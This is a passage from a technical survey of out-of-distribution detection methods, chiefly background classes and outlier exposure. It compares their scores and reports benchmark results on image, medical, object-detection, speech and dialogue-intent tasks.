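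The share of accepted inputs that are unknown depends on the mix of inputs, even though the threshold accepts the same fraction of each group. Suppose it accepts 95% of digits and 5% of everything else. If 90% of 10,000 inputs are digits, the digit reader accepts 8,550 digits and 50 other images, so 0.6% of the accepted images are not digits. If only 10% are digits, it accepts 950 digits and 450 other images, and the figure rises to 32%. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives a similar example for detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of the images in a stream are synthetic, only 13% of the alerts from an ensemble of detectors would be correct, compared with 57% for a single detector with a false positive rate 9.4 times lower.

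The shares accepted can also change if the known inputs look different in use. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that detectors calibrated on training data wrongly flagged known inputs at 1.94 times the intended rate because the known data had drifted between training and test. Correcting for proportions does not help with this drift.

If the new proportions are unknown, the developers can estimate them from unlabelled inputs. An established method corrects every input's probabilities using a guess at the proportions, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing much. Zhang and colleagues propose a quicker procedure that starts from the classes of the most confident inputs and then updates the proportions one input at a time. Both procedures assume that the images within each class look the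 same as before and that the network's probabilities are reasonably accurate.

The background class is the one most likely to violate the first assumption. If the training negatives were letters and the scanner starts to receive coffee stains, p(x|o) has changed, and adjusting the class proportions cannot correct the output. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) and *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) study a new class that appears only in deployment. Both keep the assumption for the known classes and drop it for the new one, which requires a sample of unlabelled inputs from deployment.

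### Three scores from the same quantities

A rule that thresholds the background probability ranks inputs by the score

$$s_1 = 1 - p_{K+1} = p(i \mid x)$$

A rule that thresholds the largest known-class probability ranks them by

$$s_2 = \max_k p_k = p(i \mid x)\; \max_k p(k \mid x, i)$$

Outlier exposure has no background output, but its ideal probabilities contain the same ingredients. Among training images like x, a share p(i|x) are digits with ordinary labels. The rest are negatives, for which the target is 1/K for every digit. The loss is lowest when the network's output equals the average target, so the ideal probability of class k is p(i|x) p(k|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x))/K. The score is the largest of these:

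$$s_3 = p(i \mid x)\; \max_k p(k \mid x, i) + \frac{1 - p(i \mid x)}{K}$$

Meinke and Hein (2019) had earlier built a classifier on the same mixture in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that outlier exposure leads to that classifier without explicitly modeling the two densities.

The table gives the three scores for four invented inputs to a reader with ten digits.

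| Input | p(i\|x) | Top class probability, if a digit | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shape with two loops | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| clear digit | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| digit between a 4 and a 9 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| unseen symbol, unlike the negatives | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

If the unknown inputs resemble the negatives, s₁ is the best choice, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It also accepts the digit between a 4 and a 9, which s₂ and s₃ rate below or only just above the shape with two loops. But s₁ does badly on the unseen symbol, whose p(i|x) is higher than that of a clear digit because the training negatives included nothing like it. The symbol's strokes do not fit any one digit, so s₂ and s₃ are low. These two scores are safer when the unknown inputs may differ from the negatives, provided the classifier is unsure about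 those inputs.

The scores s₂ and s₃ never differ by more than 1/K, but the difference can matter when a known input gives no clue to its class. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies which of K countries issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so given a photograph of that side, each country has a probability of 1/K. With ten countries and poker chips as negatives, the common side has an s₂ of 0.1 and a poker chip has an s₂ of 0, so a threshold can separate them. Both have an s₃ of 0.1, so s₃ cannot separate them. Outlier exposure trains the network to give poker chips equal probabilities for all countries, which is also the right answer for the common side. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s₂ for an unfamiliar situation, but leave open whether s₃ is ever fundamentally better.

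The proportions of known and background data in training affect how s₂ and s₃ rank inputs, but not how s₁ does. The shape with two loops has an r of 4 and a top class probability of 0.60. Another input might have an r of 1 and a top class probability of 0.95. With equal shares, their s₂ scores are 0.480 and 0.475, so the shape ranks slightly higher. With 90% known data, the scores are 0.58 and 0.86, so the shape ranks lower. Class weights therefore matter for anyone who uses s₂, because moving the threshold afterwards does not undo their effect on the ranking.

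### The comparison on photographs

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Their negatives were about 8.9 million photographs from the OpenImages collection, shrunk to the same 32 by 32 pixels. They trained three classifiers with the same architecture and schedule: an ordinary one, one with a background class and one with outlier exposure. They then measured FPR95 on seven collections absent from training, which included house numbers, classrooms, celebrity faces, two kinds of artificial noise and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred other classes. The mean below covers all seven and excludes OpenImages.

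| FPR95, CIFAR-10 as known data | Mean | OpenImages | House numbers | Celebrity faces | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain classifier | 53.0% | 63.7% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% |
| background class, s₁ | 18.8% | 0.05% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 72.0% |
| background class, s₂ | 16.5% | 1.7% | 7.5% | 6.3% | 55.2% |
| outlier exposure, s₃ | 15.2% | 3.5% | 9.6% | 0.5% | 54.1% |

Training on negatives cut the mean by about two thirds or more and left accuracy on the ten classes at about 95%. Over five training runs, s₂ averaged 16.0% and outlier exposure averaged 15.5%, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.3 points, so the gap between them could be chance. At 19.2%, s₁ was still worse. Applying s₃ to the background-class network gave 16.6%, almost the same as s₂, as the formulas predict.

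The s₁ score accepted 72.0% of the CIFAR-100 images, more than the plain classifier, which had trained on no negatives. The mean obscures this result because s₁ accepted almost no fresh images from OpenImages and none of the classrooms or noise, which greatly lowered its average.

### Why the background class missed CIFAR-100

The background output estimates how much more common an image is in CIFAR-10 than in OpenImages. A network can base this estimate on any trait that differs between the two collections, including the subject of the photograph and the way its collectors found, cropped and shrank it. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so a photograph in CIFAR-100 shares many incidental traits of collection and processing with the known data. For a network that relies on these traits, the photograph is like the value −3 in the example with two bell curves, which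 is rare among the known data but even rarer among the negatives.

Other experiments show how easily networks pick up such traits. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) trained networks to tell which of three large, varied image collections a photograph came from. They were right on 84.7% of new images, compared with 33% for guessing. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), researchers have run similar tests on licence plates, text and brain scans from 15 public datasets. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that merely shrinking the negatives with a different method from the one used on the known images could ruin the training. A network trained to separate the two groups was then right on every training image, but that accuracy did not carry over to other unknown images.

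The clearest evidence comes from a run in which they used 80 Million Tiny Images itself as the negatives, after excluding images that also appear in CIFAR. The FPR95 of s₁ on CIFAR-100 fell from 72.0% to 24.8%. The new negatives shared the known data's origin, so incidental traits were much less useful for telling them apart. They also showed many of the same subjects as CIFAR-100, however, and the run cannot separate the two explanations. (The creators of Tiny Images have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive images, which is why the main experiment used OpenImages.)

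The classifier part of the network provides information that s₁ lacks, because it was trained to tell cats from trucks, and the origin of a photograph doesn't help with that. It often gives CIFAR-100 images a low top class probability, so multiplying s₁ by that probability to get s₂ lowers the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 to 55.2%. However, some unclear known images now score low too, so the threshold has to drop to keep 95% of known images, and more house numbers and faces are accepted.

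A different score has the best average when the roles are reversed, so that CIFAR-100's hundred classes are the known data. OpenImages again provides the negatives. The mean now leaves out the faces, because CIFAR-100 has classes for men and women.

| FPR95, CIFAR-100 as known data | Mean | OpenImages | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain classifier | 67.6% | 80.8% | 75.5% | 80.6% |
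| background class, s₁ | 31.1% | 0.07% | 11.6% | 93.9% |
| background class, s₂ | 33.3% | 1.3% | 37.1% | 84.5% |
| outlier exposure, s₃ | 35.0% | 1.3% | 47.4% | 84.6% |

The classifier gets only about 77% of the known images right, so it is unsure about many of them, and its top class probability is a weaker guide to what is unknown. Including this probability hurts s₂ far more on house numbers than before, enough that s₁ does better on average. The pattern on CIFAR-10, the sister collection, is the same as in the first experiment but worse, and all three methods accepted more of its images than the plain classifier did.

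Negatives from the shared source, Tiny Images, helped less in this direction. With them, s₁ accepted 81.6% of CIFAR-10, about the same as a plain classifier, and 45.8% of fresh images from Tiny Images. A hundred classes probably cover so much of what Tiny Images shows that the two densities overlap.

The weight given to the negatives also mattered more with a hundred classes than with ten. Bitterwolf and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 2 times the weight of the known data and scored the background-class network with s₃. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the mean FPR95 stayed between 15.1% and 17.5%. With CIFAR-100, it fell from 41.2% at the lowest weight to 32.6% at the highest.

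### Separating the two estimates

Since s₂ is a product of two quantities, two separate networks could estimate them, one distinguishing known data from negatives and the other distinguishing the known classes from each other. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this works less well than a single network with one set of outputs for each task and all earlier layers shared. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the separate networks had a mean FPR95 of 21.4% when combined into s₃, compared with 16.1% for the shared network.

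Sharing a network improved even the class outputs, which were not trained on negatives, because the negatives had shaped the features those outputs depend on. In the shared network, the top class probability alone had a mean FPR95 of 29.3%, compared with 53.0% for the plain classifier.

This arrangement also lets developers train on known images that have no class labels, because the output for p(i|x) is trained only to predict whether an image is known. When Bitterwolf and colleagues kept the labels of one in ten CIFAR-10 images, the shared network reached 86.7% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for outlier exposure, which could not use the unlabelled ones.

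### Where the ratio is undefined

The density ratio is harder to estimate when the known data and the negatives are easy to separate. If a network gives a background probability near 0 to every digit and near 1 to every negative, the loss is close to zero, and many functions fit the examples equally well but differ in the space between the two groups. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls this the density chasm. In one of its examples, the number of training examples had to grow exponentially for the error in the ratio to shrink by equal steps. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) shows a case in which the classifier separates two groups easily but gets the ratio completely wrong. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) reports that unequal sample sizes can also cause severe errors.

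If neither the known data nor the negatives have any density at x, the formula for p(i|x) gives 0/0, so there is no correct ratio to estimate. The expected loss weights each input by how often it occurs in training, so an input that never occurs contributes nothing, whatever the network outputs for it. One network could give a coffee stain a background probability of 0.999 and another 0.001, and both could minimize the same expected loss.

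Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend negatives whose density is above zero everywhere. Uniform noise, in which every pixel takes a random value, meets this condition. Its density is constant, so s₁ ranks inputs by the density of the known data alone. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that this ranking is optimal if the unknown inputs are also distributed uniformly.

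In practice it fails badly. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise, it recognised noise perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but averaged 0.46 on seven other datasets, slightly worse than guessing. Random pixels could form a photograph of a house number, but the chance is so small that no such image will appear in training. Where the training set has no examples, the background output depends on how the network extrapolates, even if the noise has a density above zero there.

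## Results when the non-target training data resembles what arrives

A background class can work extremely well when it is trained on more suitable negative examples than random noise. A 2026 experiment on apple-leaf disease produced nearly perfect scores, partly because of the choice of test images.

### Apple leaves against cars, textures and flowers

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) compared several ways of rejecting unknown inputs on apple-leaf photographs. The five known classes, healthy leaves and four diseases, had 8,527 training images in total. The 1,600 negatives came from ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from outside ImageNet's thousand classes, chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them. Every method used the same small network, ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet.

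The unknown test images came from three other collections: 8,041 photographs of cars, 5,640 of textures and 8,189 of flowers. The last three columns of the table give the AUROC on each. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the five known classes.

| Method | Negatives | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| softmax, top probability | none | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
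| softmax, energy score | none | 0.934 | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| separate sigmoid outputs | none | 0.942 | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| background class | 1,600 | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| outlier exposure | 1,600 | 0.936 | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| energy fine-tuning | 1,600 | 0.923 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| WOODS | 1,600, mixed with leaves | 0.916 | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 |

The energy score is −log(e^{z₁} + … + e^{z_K}), which reflects the overall level of the logits, while softmax discards it. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.4, while −8, −9 and −10 give 7.6, although their softmax probabilities are identical. Energy fine-tuning lowers this score on known images and raises it on negatives. WOODS uses an unlabelled mixture, here about half leaves and half negatives, and trains the model to reject as much of it as possible without rejecting too many labelled leaves. It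 was the hardest method to train. In early runs one penalty grew until validation accuracy fell by 20%, and Shah had to cap the penalty.

The background-class network differs from the softmax classifier in having an extra output and in using sigmoids. Sigmoids turn each logit into a probability separately, so all the known classes can score low at once. The fairer baseline is therefore the network with sigmoids and no negatives. Its AUROC on flowers was already 0.794, and adding the negatives and the sixth output raised it to 0.999. Most of the small gain in accuracy over softmax also came with the sigmoids. The softmax AUROC on flowers is uncertain, since the paper's table gives 0.415 and its discussion gives 0.58.

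Shah treats the background class as an approximate upper bound and excludes it from the ranking because the method assumes that developers have labelled unknowns from the start. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images, also labelled as unknown. None of the methods trained on the three test collections, so the background class had no extra information about the test images.

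The background-class network started from the ImageNet weights, whereas outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning started from the finished leaf classifier. Outlier exposure also used a much lower learning rate, because training with it from the beginning did not converge stably on so few images. Some of the gap between 0.999 and 0.826 may come from these differences in training. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both methods on the same schedule, the results were much closer.

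### What the leaf classifier may have learned

The known images are all photographs of apple leaves from one collection, and the negatives are photographs of many other things. A network could separate the two groups by learning to tell whether an image is an apple-leaf photograph, without learning which diseases are on its list. Such a network would also reject the cars, textures and flowers.

Shah's measurements suggest that such a rule is easy to learn. In the ordinary leaf classifier, trained without negatives, the distance from an image's feature vector to its five nearest training examples separated leaves from flowers with an AUROC of 0.81. The features contained much of the difference, but the softmax output reflected it poorly. A background class gives the network an output that can represent this difference.

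A filter for photographs of the wrong subject is useful because people who use a plant-disease app will sometimes photograph a flower or a car. But diagnosing an unlisted disease as one of the four listed ones is a more dangerous mistake, and Shah's experiment includes no unseen leaf disease. An apple leaf with a fifth disease would have the same shape, colour and setting as the leaves in the known images. Shah names other crops as a likely source of unknown inputs, but none of the test sets contains their leaves. Shah also removed several less common classes from the original collection to simplify the task, and some of those images might have provided a harder test.

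### Rare skin conditions from the same clinics

Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) ran this harder kind of test on skin disease in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* Their cases came from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, where medical assistants took up to six photographs of each patient's condition with ordinary digital cameras. The known classes were the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each. The other 199 conditions were too rare for classes of their own, so the researchers split them, with no overlap, into 68 for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for the final test.

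Known cases, negatives and test unknowns all came from the same collection, and the test unknowns were conditions absent from the training data. The network was trained on 8,854 known cases and 1,111 negatives. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| softmax, top probability | 0.721 | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| outlier exposure | 0.729 | 81.0% | 68.2% |
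| one background class | 0.756 | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| 68 background outputs | 0.783 | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| 68 background outputs and group loss | 0.794 | 65.9% | 74.0% |

The single background class did better than outlier exposure on all three measures and also improved accuracy on the known conditions. But its AUROC of 0.756 is far below the 0.999 for flowers and apple leaves. In the skin photographs, the camera, clinic and subject don't indicate whether a condition is known, so the network has to tell one rash from another. An unfamiliar rash may look more like a known condition than like any of the negatives.

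The methods in the last two rows replace the single background class with a separate output for each of the 68 background conditions in the training data, and use the sum of their probabilities as the rejection score. This requires a condition label for each background image, which here came from the diagnoses of several dermatologists. The group loss adds a second term, the negative log of the total probability assigned to the correct group (known or background). This term helped at a weight of 0.1, but at a weight of 1 the AUROC fell to 0.713, slightly below that of the plain softmax classifier, and accuracy on the known conditions fell to 50.5%.

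More negatives helped too. Using the separate outputs and the group loss, Roy and colleagues raised the number of negative conditions in steps:

| Negative conditions | Negative cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 230 | 0.731 |
| 34 | 483 | 0.774 |
| 51 | 768 | 0.787 |
| 68 | 1,111 | 0.794 |

They see no plateau and expect further gains from more data, but the last step added only 0.007, less than the standard deviation of 0.010 between runs. They also note that a real clinic would see some of the rare conditions used in training, so performance there could be better than in this test.

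### Object detectors and familiar backgrounds

Object detectors have a much easier task in PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO because the test backgrounds come from the same kinds of photographs as the training negatives. A detector trained on thousands of patches of road and sky will usually recognise another one as background. This raises the usual accuracy score, which counts every false detection the same, whether it was triggered by a patch of wall or by an animal outside the target classes.

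Dhamija, Günther and colleagues argue in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (2020) that these benchmarks overestimate how well detectors reject unlisted objects in real use. In one of their examples, Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector with a background class, had been trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and labelled an object outside those classes as a cow with a probability of 0.96.

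They also point out that such detectors judge each known class by its own probability instead of choosing the most probable output. This is because the background probability is often higher than the probability of the correct class, even for a known object.

A more direct test uses photographs meant to contain only unlisted objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined an existing benchmark of this kind. A Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC reported at least one listed object in 73% of the images from OpenImages and 64% of those from MS-COCO. Some of those reports were correct, because the benchmark mistakenly included objects from PASCAL VOC classes. The researchers found people or parts of people in 106 images and dining tables in 142.

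The same type of detector trained on driving scenes more often detected nothing, with no detections in 59% and 45% of the images. By a measure of image similarity, these test photographs resembled PASCAL VOC more than the driving scenes. After removing the mistakes from the benchmark, Montoya and colleagues found the same pattern across several detectors. The detectors were more likely to give a known label to unlisted objects that resembled a known class, such as a zebra for a detector trained to recognize horses, than to objects that resembled none.

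Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, tried to reduce such errors with better negative examples. They selected about 2,000 images from Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, using categories that resemble the known classes but don't belong to them. They then fine-tuned two trained YOLOv10 detectors, treating every object in these images as background. YOLOv10 has no separate background output, so this training lowers all its class scores on such objects.

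The test images came from OpenImages, and software filtered out known objects. The "near" set contains objects that resemble the known classes, and the "far" set contains very different objects and some scenes without recognisable objects. Each set has 1,000 images. The table shows the number of false detections, and one image can have several.

| Detector trained on | Test set | Before | After |
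|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | near | 946 | 326 |
| PASCAL VOC | far | 440 | 131 |
| driving scenes | near | 701 | 133 |
| driving scenes | far | 666 | 85 |

The new negatives removed 66% to 87% of the false detections. They also lowered the driving detector's usual accuracy score by about one percentage point. The negatives and the test images came from different collections, so the improvement did not depend on a shared source. But some kinds of object may appear in both, and Wu and colleagues do not report separate results for kinds missing from training.

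Ignoring an unlisted object counts as success in this test. That suits a program that counts cars in photographs, but it may be the wrong response in a car, which has to detect a fallen mattress to steer around it. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) notes that ordinary training teaches detectors not to detect unlabelled classes. Its method adds artificial outliers to street scenes and trains the detector to report them as objects.

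### Unlisted words in speech benchmarks

A common benchmark in keyword spotting tests the background class on the same words used to train it. The benchmark uses Speech Commands, a dataset of one-second recordings of single words. Researchers usually choose ten words as keywords, such as "yes", "stop" and "left", and pool the rest in a class called "unknown". *Metric Learning for Keyword Spotting* (2020) points out that the test set contains the same unknown words as the training set, although a real device mostly picks up words that were absent from training. Researchers still use this arrangement; *PatchDSU* (2025), for example, pools 25 words as "unknown".

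Good accuracy on this benchmark shows that the network can reject new recordings of the 25 non-keywords it was trained on. It gives little information about how the network handles other words, especially ones that sound like a keyword.

### Requests that a dialogue system cannot handle

A banking assistant may be able to transfer money and report a balance, but customers will also ask it about football results. Dialogue systems sort requests into "intents", each linked to an action, and need to recognise requests that match none of them. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, a dataset for this problem. It has 150 intents with 100 training requests each, and 1,200 requests outside all of them.

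Paid online workers wrote both the in-scope and the out-of-scope requests. Some out-of-scope requests were failed attempts to write for a listed intent, and others answered prompts on topics from websites such as Quora and Wikipedia. The researchers kept all the requests from one prompt in the same part of the data, so the negatives and the test unknowns come from different prompts. They still share a source and a style, and they cover a wide range of topics.

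Larson and colleagues compared a background class, which they call a 151st intent, with a threshold on the classifier's probability. They tested seven classifiers and measured recall, the share of 1,000 out-of-scope requests that the system rejected. The background class had lower recall than the threshold for six of the seven classifiers with 100 negatives, but higher recall for all seven with 250. For BERT, a pretrained language model, the threshold rejected 52.3% of the out-of-scope requests, while the background class rejected 40.3% with 100 negatives and 59.2% with 250. Accuracy on the listed intents was between 96% and 97% in all three cases.

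The extra 150 negatives increased both the variety of the background class and its share of the training data. Another experiment helps separate these effects. It kept the 100 negatives but halved the number of listed requests, which almost doubled the share of negatives. Recall rose from 9.7% to 23.2% for one simple classifier, but only from 40.3% to 40.9% for BERT. BERT's large gain from the extra negatives therefore probably came mostly from their variety.

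Negatives in a different style were less useful. The researchers also trained a separate classifier to decide whether a request was in scope before a second one chose the intent. In one version they added 14,750 sentences from Wikipedia to the 250 negatives. In another they left out Wikipedia and reduced the listed requests to 1,000 to balance the groups. BERT's recall was 40.4% with the Wikipedia sentences and 46.5% without them, while three simpler classifiers improved with them. Because the two versions also differed in the number of listed requests, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the Wikipedia sentences. Still, BERT's recall with those sentences was below the 59.2% it reached with 250 realistic requests and a background class.

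Later results with the same 250 negatives are similar. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and its background class rejected 58.1% of the out-of-scope requests. They compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose language model that received only the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope".

| | RoBERTa with a background class | Claude Haiku 4.5 without training |
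|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests rejected | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| Share of rejections that were correct | about 98% | about 84% |
| Accuracy on listed intents | 96.0% | 89.2% |

The middle row is calculated from the paper's recall and F1 scores. Rodrigues and Vas conclude that Claude is far better than RoBERTa at recognising out-of-scope requests, but Claude also rejects more readily. It wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 in-scope test requests, while RoBERTa wrongly rejected about 11.

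RoBERTa rejects few requests partly because its training data had only one negative for every 60 listed requests, while the test had one out-of-scope request for every 4.5 listed ones. The standard correction for changed proportions would multiply the odds of the background class by about 13. RoBERTa would then reject more requests, both listed and out-of-scope, and without results at several thresholds it is unclear how much of Claude's lead would remain.

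### The condition for good results

A background class works well when the unknown inputs resemble the negatives in some respect that sets both apart from the known inputs. The unknown inputs and the negatives need not come from the same source. The negatives used with the apple-leaf photographs came from a different collection than the test flowers, but neither group shows apple leaves. The results for skin conditions and dialogue requests show that a shared source does not guarantee that the class will work well.

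Resemblance to the negatives cannot help much if the negatives themselves look like the known inputs. Take the earlier example of known and unknown inputs on two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let the centres be d apart. Suppose also that the negatives follow exactly the same distribution as the unknown inputs. An ideal background class then has an AUROC of

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

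where Φ(t) is the chance that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below t. The AUROC is 0.998 when the centres are four standard deviations apart, 0.92 when they are two apart and only 0.76 when they are one apart. More negatives from the same distribution cannot raise these figures, because the curves overlap. Only an additional measurement that separates the groups could do so, such as a close-up of the rash or a laboratory test.

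The AUROC of 0.756 for skin conditions could therefore reflect real overlap between common and rare conditions, a poor match between the 68 conditions in training and the 65 in the test, or both. Testing the same network on new cases of the 68 training conditions would help distinguish these explanations. A high score would suggest that the poor match is responsible, in which case more varied negatives might help. A low score would suggest that the photographs or the network's features do not separate rare conditions from common ones.

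## Results on classes missing from the training data

Researchers can check whether a digit classifier trained to reject letters also rejects other non-digits by testing it on new images of letters and on characters absent from training. If training improves rejection of the letters much more than rejection of the other characters, the network has mostly learned to reject letters.

### Devanagari characters, printed letters and photographs

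In 2018, Dhamija and colleagues trained networks to classify MNIST digits, using handwritten Latin letters as negatives, then tested them on 10,032 Devanagari characters. The table gives the correct classification rate on digits when the network is allowed to accept the stated share of Devanagari characters as digits.

| Method | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
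| softmax, no negatives | 0% | 0% | 7.8% | 90.1% |
| background class | 0% | 44.0% | 75.3% | 93.1% |
| entropic loss | 71.4% | 87.5% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| Objectosphere | 73.5% | 91.1% | 96.6% | 97.9% |

Training on Latin letters clearly helped the network reject a script absent from its training data. But at one false acceptance per 1,000, the background class still lost more than half of the digits, while Objectosphere lost 9%.

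The network in this experiment reduced each image to two numbers so that the researchers could plot the feature vectors. Most Devanagari characters fell in the background region, but many others landed among the digits, some far from zero, where the network gives high probabilities. Having only two features may put a background class at a disadvantage. If the last layer has no bias terms, each class's region is a wedge with its tip at zero, and a character whose feature vector points slightly outside the background wedge lands in a digit's wedge. Networks with hundreds of features have much more room to separate unknown characters from digits.

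The methods differed less on easier images. With photographs of animals and vehicles as the unknowns, the rate at one false acceptance per 1,000 was 86.2% for softmax, 95.5% for the background class and 97.4% for Objectosphere. With letters in printed typefaces, the rates were 34.0%, 71.8% and 89.7%. The printed letters are only partly unseen, because the network had trained on handwritten ones.

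Dhamija and colleagues also trained a larger network, ResNet-18 with 1,024 features, using the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the known classes. They divided CIFAR-100's groups of related classes in half, used one half as negatives, and tested on the other half and on images of house numbers.

| Method | House numbers, 1 in 1,000 | House numbers, 1 in 10 | Unseen CIFAR-100 classes, 1 in 1,000 | Unseen CIFAR-100 classes, 1 in 10 |
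|---|---|---|---|---|
| softmax, no negatives | 29.5% | 64.7% | 7.1% | 51.4% |
| background class | 30.2% | 69.8% | 16.0% | 60.5% |
| entropic loss | 23.4% | 62.1% | 17.8% | 58.6% |
| Objectosphere | 33.9% | 68.9% | 18.7% | 63.5% |
| Objectosphere, probability times feature length | 39.0% | 70.1% | 25.8% | 66.5% |

The background class did better than the entropic loss on house numbers, where the entropic loss was worse than using no negatives. On the unseen CIFAR-100 classes, the two methods were within two percentage points of each other.

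The negatives helped more with unseen CIFAR-100 classes than with house numbers. At the stricter limit, the background class more than doubled the correct classification rate with the CIFAR-100 classes but raised it by less than one point with house numbers. The known classes, the negatives and the unseen CIFAR-100 classes all come from Tiny Images, so the network could not have achieved the larger gain simply by recognising which collection a photograph came from.

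The results table in the 2018 paper covers only unseen classes. It gives no comparable figures for new images of the negative classes, so readers cannot tell how much of the benefit carried over to unseen classes.

### Three ways to divide ImageNet

In *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) designed three tests that allow this comparison. They divided ImageNet's classes using WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree. Hunting dogs, for example, are a branch of dogs, which are a branch of animals.

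| Protocol | Known classes | Negatives | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 kinds of dog | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animal classes, such as vehicles and food |
| 2 | 30 kinds of hunting dog | 31 other kinds of hunting dog | 55 other four-legged animals |
| 3 | 151 mixed classes of animals, plants and objects | 97 classes from the same branches | 164 classes from the same branches |

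In protocols 1 and 2, the negatives resemble the known classes more than the unseen classes do. A network that can tell hunting dogs apart might be expected to reject a bear easily. In protocol 3, the known, negative and unseen classes all come from the same branches, so an unseen class may be as similar to a known one as any negative is.

The training images come from ImageNet's training set, and the 50 test images for each class come from its original validation set. All the test images are therefore new to the model, but it has trained on other images of the negative classes and on none of the unseen classes.

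### Large gains on negatives, small gains on unseen classes

In 2024, Bisgin and colleagues compared three ways of training a ResNet-50 on these protocols. They trained all the networks for 120 epochs, or passes through the training data, with the same optimiser and learning rate. The table gives AUROC with the highest known-class probability as the score.

| Protocol | Test images | Softmax, no negatives | Background class | Entropic loss |
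|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | negatives | 0.781 | 0.957 | 0.993 |
| 1 | unseen classes | 0.881 | 0.888 | 0.966 |
| 2 | negatives | 0.702 | 0.865 | 0.918 |
| 2 | unseen classes | 0.773 | 0.762 | 0.818 |
| 3 | negatives | 0.736 | 0.839 | 0.912 |
| 3 | unseen classes | 0.801 | 0.810 | 0.834 |

The softmax network was not trained on either group, so its scores indicate how difficult each group is. The negatives were harder for it in all three protocols. The fairest measure of the effect of training on negatives is therefore the gain over softmax within each group.

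In protocol 1, the background class gained 0.176 on negatives and 0.008 on unseen classes. In protocol 3, the gains were 0.103 and 0.009, even though the negatives and unseen classes come from the same branches of WordNet. With the entropic loss, the gain on unseen classes was a larger share of the gain on negatives, at 40% in protocol 1, 21% in protocol 2 and 19% in protocol 3.

In protocol 2, the background class gained 0.162 in AUROC on negatives but lost 0.010 on unseen classes. That loss could be chance, because an AUROC near 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.008 with 1,500 known and 2,750 unseen test images, and training runs also vary. At a false acceptance rate of 10%, Palechor and colleagues had reported a correct classification rate of 33.9% for the background class in this protocol. Bisgin and colleagues reported 39.7% with the same stated settings. Both are below the 44% for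 softmax, so there is no sign of a benefit.

Some gains are visible at stricter limits on false acceptances but not in AUROC. In protocol 1, the background class raised the correct classification rate from 7.7% to 15.3% at one false acceptance per 1,000 unseen images, but made almost no difference at one in ten. In protocol 3, the softmax network could not meet a limit of one in 100 at any threshold, because it gave too many unseen images a probability that was equal to 1 at the computer's precision. At this limit, the correct classification rate was 24.1% with the background class and 29.4% with the entropic loss.

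Some changes that need no background class helped more. When Bisgin and colleagues scored the ordinary softmax network by its highest logit instead of its highest probability, its AUROC on unseen classes was 0.969, 0.852 and 0.836 in the three protocols, higher each time than the background class's AUROC in the table. With the same logit score, the background class reached 0.968, 0.821 and 0.849, so it was ahead only in protocol 3. But the order often changes at strict limits.

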